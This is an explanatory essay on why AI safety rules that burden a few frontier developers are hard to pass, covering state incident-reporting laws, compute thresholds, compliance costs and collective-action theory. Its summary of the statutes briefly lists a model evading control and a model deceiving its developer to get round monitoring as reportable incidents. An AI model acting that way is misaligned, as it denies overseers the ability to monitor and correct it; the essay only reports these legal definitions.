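# Why AI rules that fall on a few developers are blocked or delayed, and what gets them passed

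## The rules, the companies they bind and the basic concepts

From 1 January 2027, a company that has trained one of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models and runs it in New York must tell a state office about any serious safety failure of that model within 72 hours. California has had a similar rule since January 2026, with a limit of 15 days. The developer must pay for staff who watch for failures and lawyers who judge whether a failure must be reported, and its managers must be willing to report embarrassing facts to a regulator. The benefit goes to everyone whom an AI-assisted attack or an uncontrolled system could hurt, which in practice is the whole population, and nobody can say in advance which people a report will protect.

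Theories of collective action, which try to explain when groups manage to act for a shared interest, predict that the few developers bound by such rules will fight them harder than the many people who benefit will defend them. As a result, they predict, legislators will block the rules, delay them or weaken them. The American record so far is mixed. California, New York and Illinois have enacted oversight laws for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* reports that the federal government does not regulate the development of those models.

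### What a developer has to report, and to whom

The 72-hour duty is an example of incident disclosure, the duty to report serious safety failures of an AI system to a public body within a set time. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a "critical safety incident" has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot delay the deadline by putting off its own finding. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering the incident. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours to warn the police or another suitable authority. In New York, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*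 (2026) explains, that warning does not replace the 72-hour report.

The form is short and asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally at the time. California reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and New York reports go to DIGIT, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services.

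Both legislatures set the bar for a critical safety incident high, and in almost identical words. Three of the four kinds require actual harm:

- someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- the developer loses control of the model, and death or bodily injury results;
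- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.

A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The remaining kind of incident does not require anyone to be harmed. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

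These definitions leave out a lot. For example, a foreign intelligence service's theft of a model's weights would not trigger a report if nobody had yet been harmed. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a trade-off in which companies carry a lighter burden but governments get less information that could help them address future harms.

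Compute reporting is a duty to tell a government about large training runs or large computing clusters. Unlike incident disclosure, it applies before anything has gone wrong. The main American example is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which directed companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations, including how they protected the resulting weights and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large clusters had to report their location and computing power. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly filings, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. European Union law requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model reaches 10^25 operations or the company knows that it will.

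California and New York instead use the amount of computation in a training run to decide which developers have the other duties. Neither state requires developers to publish that amount for a new model.

### Two triggers and a disputed count

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a single multiplication, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by reward). A company becomes a frontier developer, and takes on the duties of one, as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold.

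The second trigger is revenue. A *large* frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Because affiliates count, a frontier developer that earns little itself is still large if its group earns enough. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted together with the rest of Alphabet.

This upper tier has most of the duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. They must also send the state summaries, normally every quarter, of the risks they find in their internal use of their models. New York also requires them to register. Developers in the lower tier mainly have to publish a basic transparency report with each new model, be honest about catastrophic risk, and file the incident reports.

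California requires every frontier developer to report incidents, according to both the statute and a California State Assembly committee analysis. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes New York's reporting duty the same way. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe California's duty as applying only to large developers, an understandable confusion because the fines cover fewer developers than the duty does. New York's penalty clause names only large frontier developers, and Singer and Phillips-Robins say the same of California's penalties. A small frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law without facing those fines.

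The sources disagree on whether any model has crossed the compute threshold. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, no current model has, and the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. That was already wrong when California's governor signed the law in September 2025. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much computation goes into AI models, had put Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, above the threshold of 10^26. It classed the estimate as high-precision. Even GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, a fifth of the threshold.

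It was less clear at the time which other companies had crossed the line. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that, according to outside analysts, a few models were over it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major laboratories would probably follow soon. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 below the line, at 6.4 × 10^25. But Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and if the GPT-4.5 figure were too low by that much, the model would be over the line. The list put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above the line, at 1.5 × 10^26, but labelled that figure speculative.

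Later evidence points firmly against the Brookings view. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and Infobae names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by 1 January 2027. Only companies above both thresholds have to register. Anthropic's spending is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That money pays for running models as well as training them, so it does not measure the size of any single training run. Still, a company with that budget should have little trouble reaching a level that xAI had passed by early 2025.

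Brookings also provides the best available estimate of the number of companies, about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. This conflicts with the claim that no model qualifies, because a company is a frontier developer only if it has a qualifying model, finished or under way. The estimate looks reasonable as a count of companies that might qualify, provided that xAI is included. The public evidence for Meta and Microsoft is weaker. Epoch AI's preliminary figure for Meta's largest model, still in training in mid-2025, was about half the threshold, and its list of very large models included none from Microsoft. New York's register should give the state a count based on filings.

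The rules cover few companies because legislators intended them to. The California Legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A different threshold would have covered a different set of companies. Epoch AI found 33 models from a dozen developers, including Mistral, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco, above the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Above 10^26, it had numerical estimates for only two developers. A fixed threshold will cover more models as training runs grow, and Epoch AI warns in a separate projection that regulators will have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. The revenue trigger slows the growth in the number of companies under the heavier duties, and California's Department of Technology must report every year from 2027 on whether the definitions need updating.

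### Concentrated costs, diffuse benefits and the power to say no

A concentrated cost falls on a few parties, each of which loses enough to notice and fight it. New York's law creates one by dividing the running costs of the state's AI office pro rata among the large frontier developers. If eight companies register and the shares are equal, each pays an eighth of the bill and has reason to question it. If the state's roughly 20 million residents split the same sum, each share would be too small to notice.

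The rule's benefit is diffuse, meaning that it goes to so many people that each gains too little to campaign for it. A resident of Buffalo may be slightly less likely to die in an AI-assisted attack because DIGIT hears of a failure within three days, but she cannot notice the difference. She will not see the report either, because both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests and New York's office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2028.

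She can also do nothing and free ride, which means benefiting, without contributing, from a result that others worked or paid for. A law that protects her neighbour also protects her, even if she never wrote to her senator. The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of interest groups on this temptation. Companies face it too, because a developer that stays out of a lobbying campaign still benefits if the campaign defeats the bill.

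Opposition to a bill matters only if it reaches a veto player, a person or body whose agreement is required to change the law. For an ordinary bill in New York, the veto players are the Assembly, the Senate and the governor, and any of them can get a bill changed without blocking it. The RAISE Act that passed the legislature in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Brookings. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

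An organised blocking group is an interest group that has no legal veto but can reliably get a veto player to use one. AI companies have no vote in Albany or Sacramento, so whether the developers are such a group depends on their influence over those who can veto a bill. Reliability is the hardest part of the definition to meet. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 but signed the lighter SB 53 a year later, so a company that wanted no law at all would have got its way only the first time.

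### Wilson's four kinds of policy

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson arranged these ideas in a table that students of regulation still use. He sorted policies by whether people perceive the costs as concentrated or widely spread, and did the same for the benefits. He argued that each of the four combinations produces a different kind of politics.

| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits spread |
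|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest-group politics: labour law, where unions and employers face each other | Entrepreneurial politics: car safety standards, where a few manufacturers pay and all road users gain |
| **Costs spread** | Client politics: sugar import quotas, where growers gain and every shopper pays slightly more | Majoritarian politics: state old-age pensions, where nearly everyone pays and nearly everyone expects to collect |

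Incident disclosure and compute reporting belong in the top right-hand cell, with car safety. Wilson thought such policies were hard to pass because their opponents have strong reasons to organise and their beneficiaries have little reason to. He thought they could pass, but only with what he called a policy entrepreneur, someone who speaks for people who are not organised, often helped by a scandal that puts the industry on the defensive. The lawyer Ralph Nader played that role for car safety. In March 1966 the president of General Motors apologised to a Senate subcommittee because the company had hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act the same year.

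The AI rules do not fit entirely in that cell. Brookings judges that much of SB 53 codifies practices the major companies already claim to follow, and Anthropic endorsed the final bill. A developer that already follows these practices may gain from a law that makes its rivals do the same, so the rule could have a concentrated benefit as well as a concentrated cost. Some venture capital investors also worry that expectations will spread to the young companies they fund. If they are right, the costs will fall on more companies than the two triggers cover.

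Even so, the sums at stake look small next to what the companies spend. The highest fine under New York's RAISE Act is $3 million, for a repeated violation. Anthropic spends about that much on compute and infrastructure every 40 minutes, at the rate Epoch AI reports. Yet industry groups lobbied hard against the act, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government has actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. Why are such small duties hard to pass when they fall on so few companies, all of them rich, and why have some passed anyway?

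## What the rules cost each developer

The direct cost of a rule is what a developer spends on staff hours, legal review, audits and fees to comply with it. The indirect costs come later and are harder to measure. A report to a regulator may become evidence in a lawsuit, expose a trade secret, hold up a release or worry investors just before a share offering, and a light rule may make a stricter one easier to pass. The published estimates cover almost only the direct cost, which is very small for companies of this size.

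### Estimates of the direct cost

The most specific official figure is for compute reporting. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that drafted the never-finalized reporting rule, estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on it. BIS expected that between zero and 15 companies would have to report, including owners of very large computing clusters as well as developers. If there were 15, each would spend an average of 333 hours a year, about two months of one employee's time.

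A company would have spent those hours filing quarterly notices covering training runs planned for the next six months and answering BIS's follow-up questions, which would have been due within 30 days. BIS put no dollar value on this work. Its figure covers only the survey, not the tests and security measures that companies would describe in their answers.

Industry groups thought the figure was far too low. *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), from CCIA, a trade association of computer and internet companies, argued that the figure "vastly underestimates" the work and asked for filings once or twice a year instead of four times. CCIA gave no estimate of its own.

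In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Rinehart (2025) checked official estimates of compliance time by asking three AI chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours. For the first year of the BIS rule, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart concluded that official estimates are probably too low, but for this rule one chatbot's estimate was below the official figure and another was close to it. He also cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 federal paperwork estimates, which found large errors in both directions.

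*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) used the same method to estimate that complying with New York's RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart opposed the bill, and his estimate covers an early version that required yearly outside audits, which the final law does not. His range is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for the final law, though chatbot answers are weak evidence either way.

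The table converts the hours to dollars at two rates that Rinehart quotes for other rules: $100.61 an hour, the wage that economists working for California assumed for lawyers, and $395 an hour, a market rate for contract software engineers.

| First-year estimate, per company | Hours | At $100.61 an hour | At $395 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal compute reporting, BIS figure for 15 companies | 333 | $34,000 | $132,000 |
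| Federal compute reporting, highest chatbot answer | 1,140 | $115,000 | $450,000 |
| RAISE Act, lowest chatbot answer | 1,070 | $108,000 | $423,000 |
| RAISE Act, highest chatbot answer | 2,810 | $283,000 | $1.11 million |

Leading law firms charge much more than $395 an hour. But even at $1,500 an hour, the highest estimate would come to about $4.2 million.

The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants, but gave no estimate for developers. It analysed a draft that sent incident reports to the Attorney General and required audits from 2030, and the final law does neither. Encode (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the committee that the duties were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".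 Encode wanted the bill to pass, but it had a point, because only the extra work matters and large developers were already publishing safety frameworks.

Developers also pay New York's charge for its AI office. If that office cost the same $2 million a year and eight companies split the cost equally, each would pay $250,000.

Illinois also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 to check that they meet the law's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, objected in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that no recognised standards or certified auditors exist for these audits. That makes the price of an audit hard to predict, and NetChoice gave no estimate.

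*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000, or add up to 17% to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) applies the €400,000 figure to "some types of AI systems" and traces the 17% to a 2021 study. In 2021, the draft act had no separate duties for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. The two figures are equal only for a system that costs about €2.4 million to develop. For a training run that costs €1 billion, 17% would be €170 million, and neither paper gives evidence that writing documentation would cost that much.

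### The same bill for a small and a large company

Suppose all these duties together cost a developer $10 million a year, nine times the highest figure in the table. That is 2% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold and about 0.014% for a company with revenue of $70 billion. If both companies kept a tenth of their revenue as profit, the duties would cost the smaller company a fifth of its profit and the larger one about one seven-hundredth.

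The burden differs by a factor of 140 because most of the work does not grow with sales. Each company must write one safety framework, review it once a year, renew its New York registration at least every two years and keep someone on call who can quickly decide whether an incident qualifies. Some costs vary, since a developer that releases more models writes more transparency reports, but a company with 140 times the revenue does not release 140 times as many models. Fixed costs are therefore hardest on the smallest company the rule covers, and large companies may welcome them for that reason.

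Companies below the revenue threshold escape most of the duties, but those that cross it take on the full set at once. A developer whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million must meet all of them the next year. The Illinois audit applies only above the threshold, so a company that has just crossed it has the most to lose, although NetChoice warned that the audit would hurt start-ups. New York could make its fee less lopsided by charging in proportion to revenue, since the statute calls for "pro rata" shares without saying what they should be proportional to.

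A cost of 0.014% of revenue does little to explain why the largest developers would fight the rules hard. The staff hours matter somewhat more than their dollar cost suggests, because few engineers can describe how a company protects a training run, and they have other work. Even so, serious resistance probably has other causes.

### Costs that the estimates leave out

Lawsuits are the largest of these costs if a model causes serious harm. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that Illinois and New York expressly bar private suits over violations of their laws, while California has no such bar and lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation. But New York's RAISE Act, as published by the State Senate, leaves existing legal rights and remedies in place, so people harmed by a model could still sue its developer for negligence.

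Their lawyers would want the incident report because it contains the company's own reasons for thinking the incident serious and helps to establish when the company knew about it. The exemption from public-records requests keeps the report from journalists and rivals, but a court can still order the company to produce it. The 72-hour limit also forces a developer to write its account before it has finished investigating, although it may amend the report later. For a developer sued over a catastrophe, a badly worded report would be a much greater risk than a $3 million fine.

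A published safety framework creates a similar legal risk. Plaintiffs can argue that the company fell short of its own standard, and New York can fine a large developer that does not follow its framework. A company that already had a voluntary framework may spend almost nothing extra on writing it, but may no longer be free to ignore it when in a hurry.

A more ordinary worry is that the rules could expose trade secrets. BIS itself called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive", and its rule would have required companies to email it about training runs they had not yet started. Rivals could learn from a leak when to expect the next model. CCIA asked for a more secure way to submit the information, limits on how much BIS collected, and an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. The state laws partly address such concerns. New York lets developers redact trade secrets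 from what they publish if they describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. Some risk remains because the state office still holds confidential files from several competitors.

How much a rule slows releases depends on whether it requires a document or a decision about whether the model can be released. Developers can publish New York's transparency report on the same day as the model, and nobody has to approve the release. A system card, the technical document that developers already publish with a new model, counts as compliance if it contains the required information. By contrast, NetChoice described the Illinois bill as prohibiting the release of a model that poses an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and complained that the bill didn't define how much risk was unreasonable.

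A short delay can cost a developer more than a year of paperwork. If the hypothetical company with $70 billion in revenue expects a new model to bring in a tenth of that, each day of delay postpones about $19 million in revenue, almost twice the company's yearly compliance bill.

Bad publicity would hurt a company most just before it first sells shares to the public. If a report of a serious failure took 1% off the value of a company worth $500 billion, its owners would lose $5 billion, or 500 times the hypothetical compliance bill. New York's confidentiality rules limit this danger, but when the state publishes anonymous totals for a handful of registered companies, readers may be able to guess which one had the incident. A company selling shares must tell investors about material risks anyway, so the AI law would cause only part of the damage. We can only guess how much this worry has shaped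 any developer's lobbying.

The last indirect cost is that one law can lead to more expensive ones. SB 53's drafters removed audits before it passed, and Illinois then enacted them. New York's office must include any recommended changes to the law in its yearly reports, which start in 2028. A proposed California ballot measure would create a commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees, assessments and penalties. If eight companies split $40 million, each would pay $5 million, more than any estimate for the existing duties. A developer that considers future laws therefore has reason to oppose a cheap law, or to support it in the hope of preventing an expensive one.

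The companies' conduct suggests that they resist open-ended costs more than paperwork. Singer and Phillips-Robins report that critics of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, objected to new liability for AI harms, a required ability to shut models down and identity checks on cloud customers. None of these is mainly a matter of staff hours. OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois law despite its yearly audit, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. CCIA did complain about quarterly filings, but BIS had specifically asked for comments on the schedule, so the complaint is weak evidence of what CCIA's members minded most. The inference is tentative, because companies rarely say in public that they fear lawsuits.

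### How the trigger moves the cost

Legislators can change who pays without changing the duties themselves, by choosing a different trigger, the fact that brings a company under the rule.

A model-based trigger depends on a property of the model, usually the computation used to train it. A developer's costs then rise with the number of its models that qualify, and a developer that gets strong results from less training pays nothing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, yet it beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, partly because it did more computation while answering.

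Counting the operations adds to a developer's compliance costs. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the computation used to generate artificial training data. A narrow count takes little work but is easy to game. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) describe a loophole in which a developer trains an expensive "teacher" model, trains a second model on its outputs and reports only the second model's computation. They propose counting everything the developer spent on the way to the final system and requiring an itemised report that regulators can audit. They acknowledge that this could add to the burden and put sensitive information at risk.

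Ball and Ramakrishnan's Carnegie proposal would instead use an entity-based trigger, which depends on the company. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. At that threshold, the hypothetical $10 million bill is 1% of the research budget. A spending trigger also covers different companies from a revenue trigger. A start-up that has raised several billion dollars from investors but sells little would escape the heavier duties in California and New York, but the Carnegie proposal would cover it.

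Under the entity-based approach, a company could also report at regular intervals on all its systems, so its lawyers would not have to decide whether each update counts as a new model. A developer could try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among five to ten American firms. Their answer is weaker on the risk that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well below the spending threshold, and they concede that their approach might then be inadequate on its own. California and New York already combine a model-based trigger with an entity-based one.

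A use-based trigger, which applies rules according to how an AI system is used, moves much of the cost to deployers, the businesses that use the system. New York's law avoids this by excluding companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Newsom leaned toward a use-based trigger when he vetoed SB 1047. He objected that the bill imposed strict standards on large models even for basic functions, without considering whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings.

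Texas considered a use-based bill, HB 1709, until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and larger business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs, loans, health care and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its wording was broad enough to cover an employer that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

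California's privacy rules require risk assessments from businesses that handle personal data in certain ways, including for automated decisions. Rinehart reports that the state's economists expected the rules to reach between 13,082 and 52,326 businesses and to take each one 120 hours in the first year. The total, between 1.6 million and 6.3 million hours, is at least 300 times the BIS total for compute reporting, although each business would pay only about $6,800. Developers could still lose sales under such rules because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, customers who face more paperwork for using AI may buy less of it.

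## Why a few companies organise and the public mostly does not

A company deciding whether to fight a rule has to compare the cost of the rule with the cost of a campaign, and judge how much the campaign would change the outcome. A citizen deciding whether to defend the rule faces the same calculation with much smaller sums. Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why the company usually organises and the citizen usually does not, and much of the later theory of lobbying starts from his argument.

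### Olson's condition

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that a common interest is not enough to make people organise, because each member of a group does best to free ride on the others' efforts. In a large group everybody can reason this way, and then nobody campaigns, even though all of them would gain if a campaign succeeded. Many political scientists of the time had assumed that people would organise to pursue a common interest just as one person pursues a private one.

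Small groups can escape this trap, and Olson stated when. Let *V* be the group's total gain from some result, such as the defeat of a bill. Let *C* be the cost of getting that result and *F* the fraction of the gain that goes to one member. That member gains *F* × *V*, so it comes out ahead by paying the whole cost itself if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*, or in other words if

*F* > *C* / *V*

If a campaign costs a tenth of what the group would gain, any member that gets more than a tenth of the gain has reason to pay for it alone.

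Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to act alone, so the group can get what it wants without any organisation. In an "intermediate" group no single member gains that much, but the group is small enough that members notice when one of them doesn't contribute. They may or may not agree to share the cost. A "latent" group is so large that one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone else, and Olson expected it to do nothing unless somebody changed its members' incentives. Large groups are also harder to organise, because someone has to find the members, persuade them and bargain over who contributes what.

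### Five companies and 100 million adults

Suppose a rule would cost five companies $200 million each and benefit 100 million adults by $20 each. The costs total $1 billion and the benefits $2 billion, so the rule is worth having. Suppose also that a $10 million campaign, for or against, changes the rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points.

| | One company, campaigning against | One citizen, campaigning for |
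|---|---|---|
| Stake in the rule | $200 million | $20 |
| Value of a 10-point shift to that member | $20 million | $2 |
| Value of a 10-point shift to the whole group | $100 million | $200 million |
| Member's share of the group's gain (*F*) | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100 million |
| Share needed to act alone (*C* / *V*) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |

Each company would gain twice what the campaign costs, so any of the five would pay for it alone. The citizens have more to gain as a group, and ten cents from each of them would pay for a campaign worth $2 to each. But one person's ten cents buys only a hundred-millionth of the campaign's effect, which is worth two millionths of a cent to that person. If only the companies campaign, the bill's chance of passing falls from 50% to 40%. The public then loses $200 million in expected benefits, and the companies save $100 million in expected costs.

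Even the companies will probably spend less than is best for them as a group. Suppose a second $10 million campaign cuts the chance of passage by 6 more percentage points, and a third cuts it by 4. The second is worth $12 million to a single company, so one might still pay for it. The third is worth $40 million to the five companies together but only $8 million to each, so none would fund it alone. If one company had $400 million at stake, it would gain $16 million from the third campaign and pay for it, and the others would benefit without paying. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

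The number of companies a rule covers matters less than how much it costs each one. If 20 companies shared the $1 billion equally, each would have $50 million at stake and gain $5 million from the first campaign, so at least three would have to fund it together to come out ahead. But if the rule cost each company $200 million, each would still gain $20 million and be willing to pay for the campaign alone. Most duties in the frontier AI laws impose this second kind of cost, because each developer must write its own framework and file its own reports regardless of how many others do. Extending these duties to more companies therefore adds opponents without giving any of them less reason to fight. New York's charge for its AI office is an exception, because each developer pays less as more register.

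The $200 million stake is far above the direct cost of the existing rules. If a $10 million campaign buys a 10-point shift, a company has reason to pay for it alone only if it expects to lose more than $100 million. Even if all the duties together cost $10 million a year, which is a deliberately high guess, they would take ten years to reach that sum. So a developer that pays for a large campaign against a disclosure law either thinks influence costs less than this or fears something beyond the paperwork, such as lawsuits, delayed releases or stricter laws later.

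### How large groups organise anyway

Many large groups do have lobbies. Olson explained this with selective incentives, which are rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who refuse. A union can make membership a condition of the job. An association can sell its members something useful and use the proceeds to lobby.

Two American farm groups show the difference that member benefits can make. The Grange, a farmers' movement founded in 1867, spread quickly across the plains but was insignificant by the 1880s. The American Farm Bureau Federation lasted, and Olson traced its success to a government programme. From 1914 federal and state governments paid for county agents who taught farmers better methods, and many states required a county to form a farmers' association before it could have an agent. Farmers joined for the advice because members got the agent's help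 first, and their dues later supported a national lobby.

Industries need less of this help. Olson cited a count of 421 trade associations in metal products, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. Many also gave members credit references, statistics or technical advice. An association that exists for other purposes is already organised when a new bill appears. CCIA and NetChoice, the trade associations that objected to federal compute reporting and the Illinois audits, were well established before anyone proposed a frontier AI law.

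But Olson saw business as a whole as a latent group. About 5% of the National Association of Manufacturers' thousands of members supplied half its money, and it often failed to stop laws it opposed. He concluded that single industries had disproportionate power over questions that mattered mainly to them, while business in general had failed to stop social-welfare legislation and progressive taxation.

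People who might be hurt by an AI system have no obvious selective incentive to organise. They don't share an employer or buy a common service from an association that could also lobby for them. Charities and donors pay for much public-interest advocacy, but Olson said his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic groups.

### What Stigler, Peltzman and Becker changed

Olson explained which groups organise, and in 1971 the economist George Stigler asked what an organised industry gets from the government. In *The theory of economic regulation*, he argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. A company can use the state's power to keep out new rivals, hold up prices or hamper substitutes. It may prefer such rules to a cash subsidy, because new entrants would claim a share of the cash. Stigler regarded rules that truly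 hurt an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions.

In his account, voters let this happen because they would save too little from each policy change to justify the trouble of learning about it. He thought informed voters would reject the oil import quotas of the time in a direct vote, since the quotas cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. But a representative who refuses favours to ten large industries makes determined enemies of all ten, and cannot stay in office on the support of people who each save a little on petrol.

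One of Stigler's tests used American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways competed with trucks mainly on short journeys, so he expected them to press for low limits where the average rail journey was short. He expected farmers to press for high limits where they owned many trucks. Both patterns appeared, and together with road quality they accounted for half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks and a quarter for six-wheeled ones. He admitted that the results of a second test, on occupational licensing, were not robust. A retrospective in ProMarket, which the University of Chicago's Stigler Center publishes, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives the sentence about industries acquiring regulation as the main example.

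Olson's condition suggests that AI developers will try to stop a costly rule, whereas Stigler's theory suggests that the rules that do pass will suit them. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies both theories to new technology and expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the milder form that the economist Sam Peltzman later gave Stigler's thesis. A rule can protect people and still favour large companies. The banking reforms of 2010, for example, were meant to make banks safer, but their fixed costs drove many small banks out of business. The AI laws carry fixed costs too, but most of their duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so they do little to keep start-ups out, at least until a start-up grows. Stigler had noticed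 that the oil import quotas of 1959 also favoured small companies. The smallest refineries could import oil equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8%.

Peltzman's model, published in 1976, describes a politician who wants support from both an industry and the public. The first concession to the industry wins a good deal of gratitude and annoys few voters. Each further concession wins less and annoys more people, so the politician stops partway, and neither side usually gets everything it wants. New York's RAISE Act ended in this kind of compromise when Governor Hochul signed it with maximum fines a tenth of those the legislature had first passed. One case doesn't prove the model, but under the model a weakened law is more likely than one passed intact or a veto.

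*A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) added the effect of deadweight cost, the value that a policy destroys without giving it to anybody. Suppose a subsidy gives farmers $100 and costs taxpayers $110. If clumsy administration raises the cost to $150, taxpayers have more reason to fight the subsidy, and farmers must overcome stronger opposition for the same $100. Competition between pressure groups therefore tends to eliminate the most wasteful policies, even if no politician cares about efficiency.

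Becker's argument suggests that the rule in the example has some chance, since defeating it would cost the public $2 billion to save the companies $1 billion. But the outcome also depends on how good each group is at producing political pressure. Even if the rule's benefits were ten times as large, a 10-point shift would be worth only $20 to each citizen, too little to justify one of them spending $10 million. Legislators also have a practical reason to remove duties that take up engineers' time without giving a regulator useful information, because such duties create opponents and no supporters.

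### A race between regulators and a growing industry

These theories mostly treat the strength of each side as given. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, asks what happens when one side is growing fast. Regulators can't write good rules for a new technology until they know what harm it does, and they learn this mainly by watching people use it. But as more people use it, the industry grows and gains political power. By the time regulators know which rules they need, the industry may be strong enough to block those rules.

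Callander, a Stanford political economist, traces an industry's political power to four sources. Numbers are the votes of the people who work in the industry and its supply chain. Message is how much sympathy the public has for the industry. Money pays for campaigns and donations. Coverage is where the votes are cast, which matters because an electoral system gives some places more weight than others. An industry can have a lot of one and little of another, so its political power need not match its market power.

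Frontier developers clearly have money. Their workforces are small for companies of their wealth, which limits their numbers, but their supply chain also includes chip makers, cloud companies and data centre builders. A data centre in a district with a close election could also give the industry some coverage. Developers may also use their influence against later rivals. Callander warns that the first companies in a market can lobby for technical standards that favour their own approach, which discourages others from trying a different one.

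His remedies are meant to keep market success from turning into political power. Legislators could give AI to an independent agency, which would be harder to pressure because overriding it can take more than a simple majority in the legislature. He thinks a new agency would reduce the risk of industry capture. A more modest step is to assign AI clearly to one existing agency before companies can seek out the friendliest one. New York has combined the two approaches by setting up its AI office inside an established financial regulator.

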